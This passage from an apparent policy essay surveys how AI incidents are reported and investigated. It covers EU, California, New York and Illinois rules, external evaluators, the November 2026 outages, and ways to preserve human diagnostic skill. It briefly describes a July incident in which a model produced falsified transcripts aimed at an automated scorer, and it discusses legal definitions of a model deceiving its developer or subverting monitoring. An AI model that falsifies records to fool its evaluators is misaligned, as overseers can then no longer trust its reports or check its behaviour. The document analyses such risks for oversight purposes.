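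*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to AI companies' employees, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. An accountant with comparable ties would probably have to decline an audit. The staff shortage may ease, since METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Anthropic's power to withdraw access is a more serious problem, and the comparison with banking fails here because a bank cannot end its examiners' access.

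The argument for these arrangements is that outsiders would know far less without them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the July break-in, which happened much earlier in development. An evaluator already inside the company also knows its systems before an incident and could begin work on the first day. However, OpenAI's agreements are for planned assessments of chosen topics, and the published terms give none of the four a right to investigate future incidents.

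### A duty to report and a power to investigate

Lawmakers have been quicker to require companies to report incidents than to give anyone the power to investigate. A company that reports an incident chooses the evidence and explains its own failure, while an investigator with legal powers can demand the evidence that the company left out.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, such as those that companies use to screen job applicants. Sidhu and colleagues set out the reporting deadlines: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. The provider then has to investigate. During the investigation, it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, but it does not need their permission.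 A company that wants to repair a system quickly could inform the authorities, save an exact copy of the old version and then make the change.

The Act also requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. That would preserve evidence of a problem that took ten weeks to notice, while a 30-day retention limit would not. But the Act's list of high-risk uses probably doesn't cover an ordinary financial advice assistant like the one in Dehghantanha and Homayoun's invented case.

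These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems until as late as December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for those inside regulated products. The proposal did not postpone Article 73, but its duty to report incidents in high-risk systems may have little effect until the rules defining those systems apply.

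European authorities can also demand documents and data about a high-risk system and, if other methods are not enough, its source code. The Commission can require access to general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol to evaluate them, and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. These powers are mainly for checking whether a company has complied with the Act, whereas an accident board would also look for causes that broke no rule.

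California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. The law defines these incidents narrowly. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer counts without injury, but only if the deception subverts the developer's controls or monitoring, occurs outside a test designed to elicit it, and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

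The July break-in injured nobody, so OpenAI could have argued that most of it fell outside this definition. The falsified transcripts might have qualified as deception, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure cyberattacks, not dishonesty. But lawyers could dispute whether small test entries, aimed at an imagined automated scorer, showed a higher risk of catastrophe.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Sidhu and colleagues note that its final version adopts California's definition of a safety incident. An earlier version tied the definition to a threshold of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. Neither state's law creates an NTSB-like body with the right to enter a developer's offices and run the model after an incident.

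Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. No other state required this when the governor signed the bill in July 2026. Auditors can check whether a company keeps usable logs and follows its own safety plan, which would help a later investigation. But an annual audit may come many months after an incident, when some of the evidence is gone.

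### The outages of November 2026

Two failures show what happens when no outsider has a duty to investigate. Roda states in *When nobody checks the work* that neither has been linked to AI. Microsoft's email service began to fail around the world on 12 November 2026, and the trouble lasted most of a day. The next afternoon, the FAA stopped departures at every US airport for more than four hours. The FAA had expanded a new AI planning system nationwide three days earlier, which made it an obvious possible cause, but officials did not connect it to the outage.

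Microsoft investigated itself and published a preliminary report. Hanson (2026), in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*, summarises its explanation: a fix from July contained a hidden defect, traffic surged, and nearly 14 percent of capacity was already offline for another reason. At the worst point, more than 80 percent of the servers stopped responding. Load tests had missed the defect, partly because they focused on weaker hardware. The explanation gives several contributing causes, as Allspaw recommends, and includes a failure in Microsoft's own testing.

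The FAA is investigating together with L3Harris, the contractor that runs its telecommunications network. Network problems spread across 17 of the 22 centres that control aircraft between airports, and operators cancelled about 12,462 flights after the stop, though not all because of it. The initial findings point to two sites that flooded the network with data, including one in Arkansas where L3Harris had been installing a router. According to Roda, the FAA's backup communications use the same network. Both organisations are therefore investigating their own work, since L3Harris's installation and the FAA's choice of backup are possible causes.

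No published official account examines the November failures together. Senator Mark Warner has suggested that organisations are rushing to repair flaws found by AI faster than their systems can absorb the changes. If so, AI could have contributed indirectly even though no AI system malfunctioned. But Microsoft's defect dated from July, and the FAA's trouble came during a router installation. An independent board could examine internal schedules to find out whether pressure to patch played any part in either case. Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, blames routine work on live systems and wants a person who understands the system to approve each change, which is possible only if the company still employs such a person.

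In the United States, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which President Biden created by executive order in 2021, might have done this. It completed three reviews and was in the middle of a fourth when the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025, and it has had no members since. It might not have taken up the outages, because all its completed reviews concerned attacks or security flaws. It also could not issue subpoenas, and officials decided which incidents it could examine.

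Even so, the board showed that an outside investigator can test a company's own account of an incident. In 2023 Microsoft said publicly how Chinese hackers had probably obtained a key that opened government email accounts. The board found that Microsoft had no evidence for this explanation, and Microsoft corrected its statement only in March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it. The board's report the following month blamed the breach on a "cascade" of avoidable errors at Microsoft.

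Hanson reports that Representative Andrew Garbarino asked for a review of the board's structure before it was revived, because it had no mechanism to prevent conflicts of interest. Several of its members worked for technology or security companies. The NTSB lets company employees take part in investigations as parties but does not let them vote on the findings, and a new board could do the same.

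Two bills in Congress would create a successor. The ROOT CAUSE Act, which Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres introduced on 17 November, would set up a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside the government's cybersecurity agency. In September, Senator Ed Markey had proposed an independent board with subpoena power, which would be closer to the NTSB. The Luttrell and Torres board would sit within the same department that removed the previous board's members, though a board created by law would be harder to abolish. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them by 3 January 2027.

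### Keeping people able to investigate

A board with full legal powers would still need staff who can question an AI's diagnosis. Companies and regulators could try several ways to maintain that ability. Researchers have tested versions of most of these in other fields, but apparently none in a controlled trial with people who investigate AI-caused incidents.

Experiments with pilots suggest that practising without AI works better if the practice is unpredictable. In a 2018 simulator study, Annemarie Landman and colleagues trained one group of airline pilots on varied, unexpected problems and another on predictable ones. The first group coped better with a later surprise. This fits Casner's finding that pilots who had practised a few familiar instrument failures did no better than the others in the experiment. An incident team could take closed cases, hide the agent's report and have engineers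 work from the original logs. This would not delay the recovery of any service, and the team could compare the engineers' answers with a cause that tests had already confirmed. Replaying old cases would not prepare people for entirely new ones, but it would show managers whether engineers can still diagnose incidents without the agent.

Medicine and aviation have long relied on apprenticeships, but an apprenticeship can continue in name after a machine has taken over the apprentice's work. Matthew Beane described this in a 2019 study of surgical training. Senior surgeons need a trainee's hands in open surgery but can do almost all of a robotic operation alone, so many trainees mostly watched and qualified with little skill at using the robot. A junior investigator who reads an agent's report alongside an expert could be in the same position. It would probably be better for the junior to write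 down a diagnosis, and the evidence for it, before seeing the agent's. This is only a proposal, but it resembles the arrangement that seems to have worked for new endoscopists, who still had to judge each mark the software made.

**Manual checks of random samples.** Election officials already do this in several US states, where they compare a random sample of paper ballots with the machine count. For incidents, the arithmetic is encouraging when errors are common. Suppose an agent closes 1,000 cases and gets 5 percent wrong. If people reinvestigate 50 at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one error is

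1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92 percent.

If checkers recognise only 60 percent of errors, the chance of finding one falls to about 78 percent. If the agent gets just 1 percent wrong, the chance that the sample contains any error is about 39 percent, so even perfect checkers would usually find none. A company worried about rare but grave errors should therefore sample serious incidents much more heavily than minor ones.

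Checkers also get worse when there is little to find. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched images for tools among other objects. They missed about 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and about 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. Airports address this by inserting fake images of weapons among those that baggage screeners see. An incident team could plant some wrong diagnoses among the real ones, as Bono did with emails, to keep reviewers alert and to measure d, the share of wrong diagnoses that they catch.

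**A second model from another maker.** This is the cheapest measure, but the evidence suggests that its value is limited. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written separately to the same specification, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. AI models have the same problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study by Elliot Kim and colleagues, found that on one set of test questions, two models gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time when both were wrong. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A second model's agreement should therefore count for less than a successful test, and its disagreement is useful mainly for showing investigators where to look.

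**Self-hosted models approved in advance.** Hugging Face used a self-hosted model in a real incident in July, after commercial models refused to handle the attacker's code. The incident showed why such a model is needed, though one success is not a systematic test. SANS, a company that trains security staff, recommends arranging a model before an incident, because buying and setting one up can take weeks. It suggests that most organisations rent computing capacity instead of buying their own chips, and use software that can switch between models. It also advises testing the model for hidden behaviour beforehand, which Hugging Face's team acknowledged it had not yet done. SANS has an interest in this advice because it sells courses in these skills, but the July incident supports its recommendation to arrange a model in advance. A self-hosted model does not by itself preserve human skill.

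### Whether the measures are worth their cost

There are reasonable arguments for having engineers repeat very little of an agent's work. They could use that time to prevent the next failure. If agents keep improving, a company could pay for years to preserve a skill that it will hardly ever use. The accounting manager at AccComp still thought the software had been worth having after the team lost its skill. Bono's results even suggest that human review of some cases adds almost nothing. A slower diagnosis during a live incident can also harm people.

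The decision depends on numbers like the following, which are invented. Suppose the company with 42 incidents a month, or 504 a year, has an agent that is right 95 percent of the time. The agent makes about 25 wrong diagnoses a year, and reviewers catch 20 percent of them, so about 20 get through. Suppose engineers also reinvestigate four closed cases a month, at ten hours each and $100 an hour, which costs $48,000 a year. If this practice raises the share of errors caught to 40 percent, about 15 get through, and the company pays roughly $9,500 for each additional error caught.

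The practice is poor value if a wrong diagnosis usually means another hour of slow service. If one in 50 leads to a million-dollar loss, a wrong diagnosis costs at least $20,000 on average and the practice pays for itself. The improvement from 20 to 40 percent is the least certain number, because nobody has measured it. If practice raised the share only to 25 percent, each avoided error would cost about $38,000. A company could measure the improvement by planting errors before and after a few months of practice, and stop the practice if the reviewers did not improve.

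The company's own costs also leave out harm to other people. An agent that leaks strangers' bank details may cost its operator little if nobody traces the leak, so the operator has less reason to pay for investigators than the public does. This is one argument for keeping some investigative skill in a public board. Thousands of companies could not each maintain a team for rare, serious incidents, and most would have too few to practise on. A national board would see incidents from many companies and could spread the cost among them, as the NTSB does for airlines that may go decades without a fatal crash.
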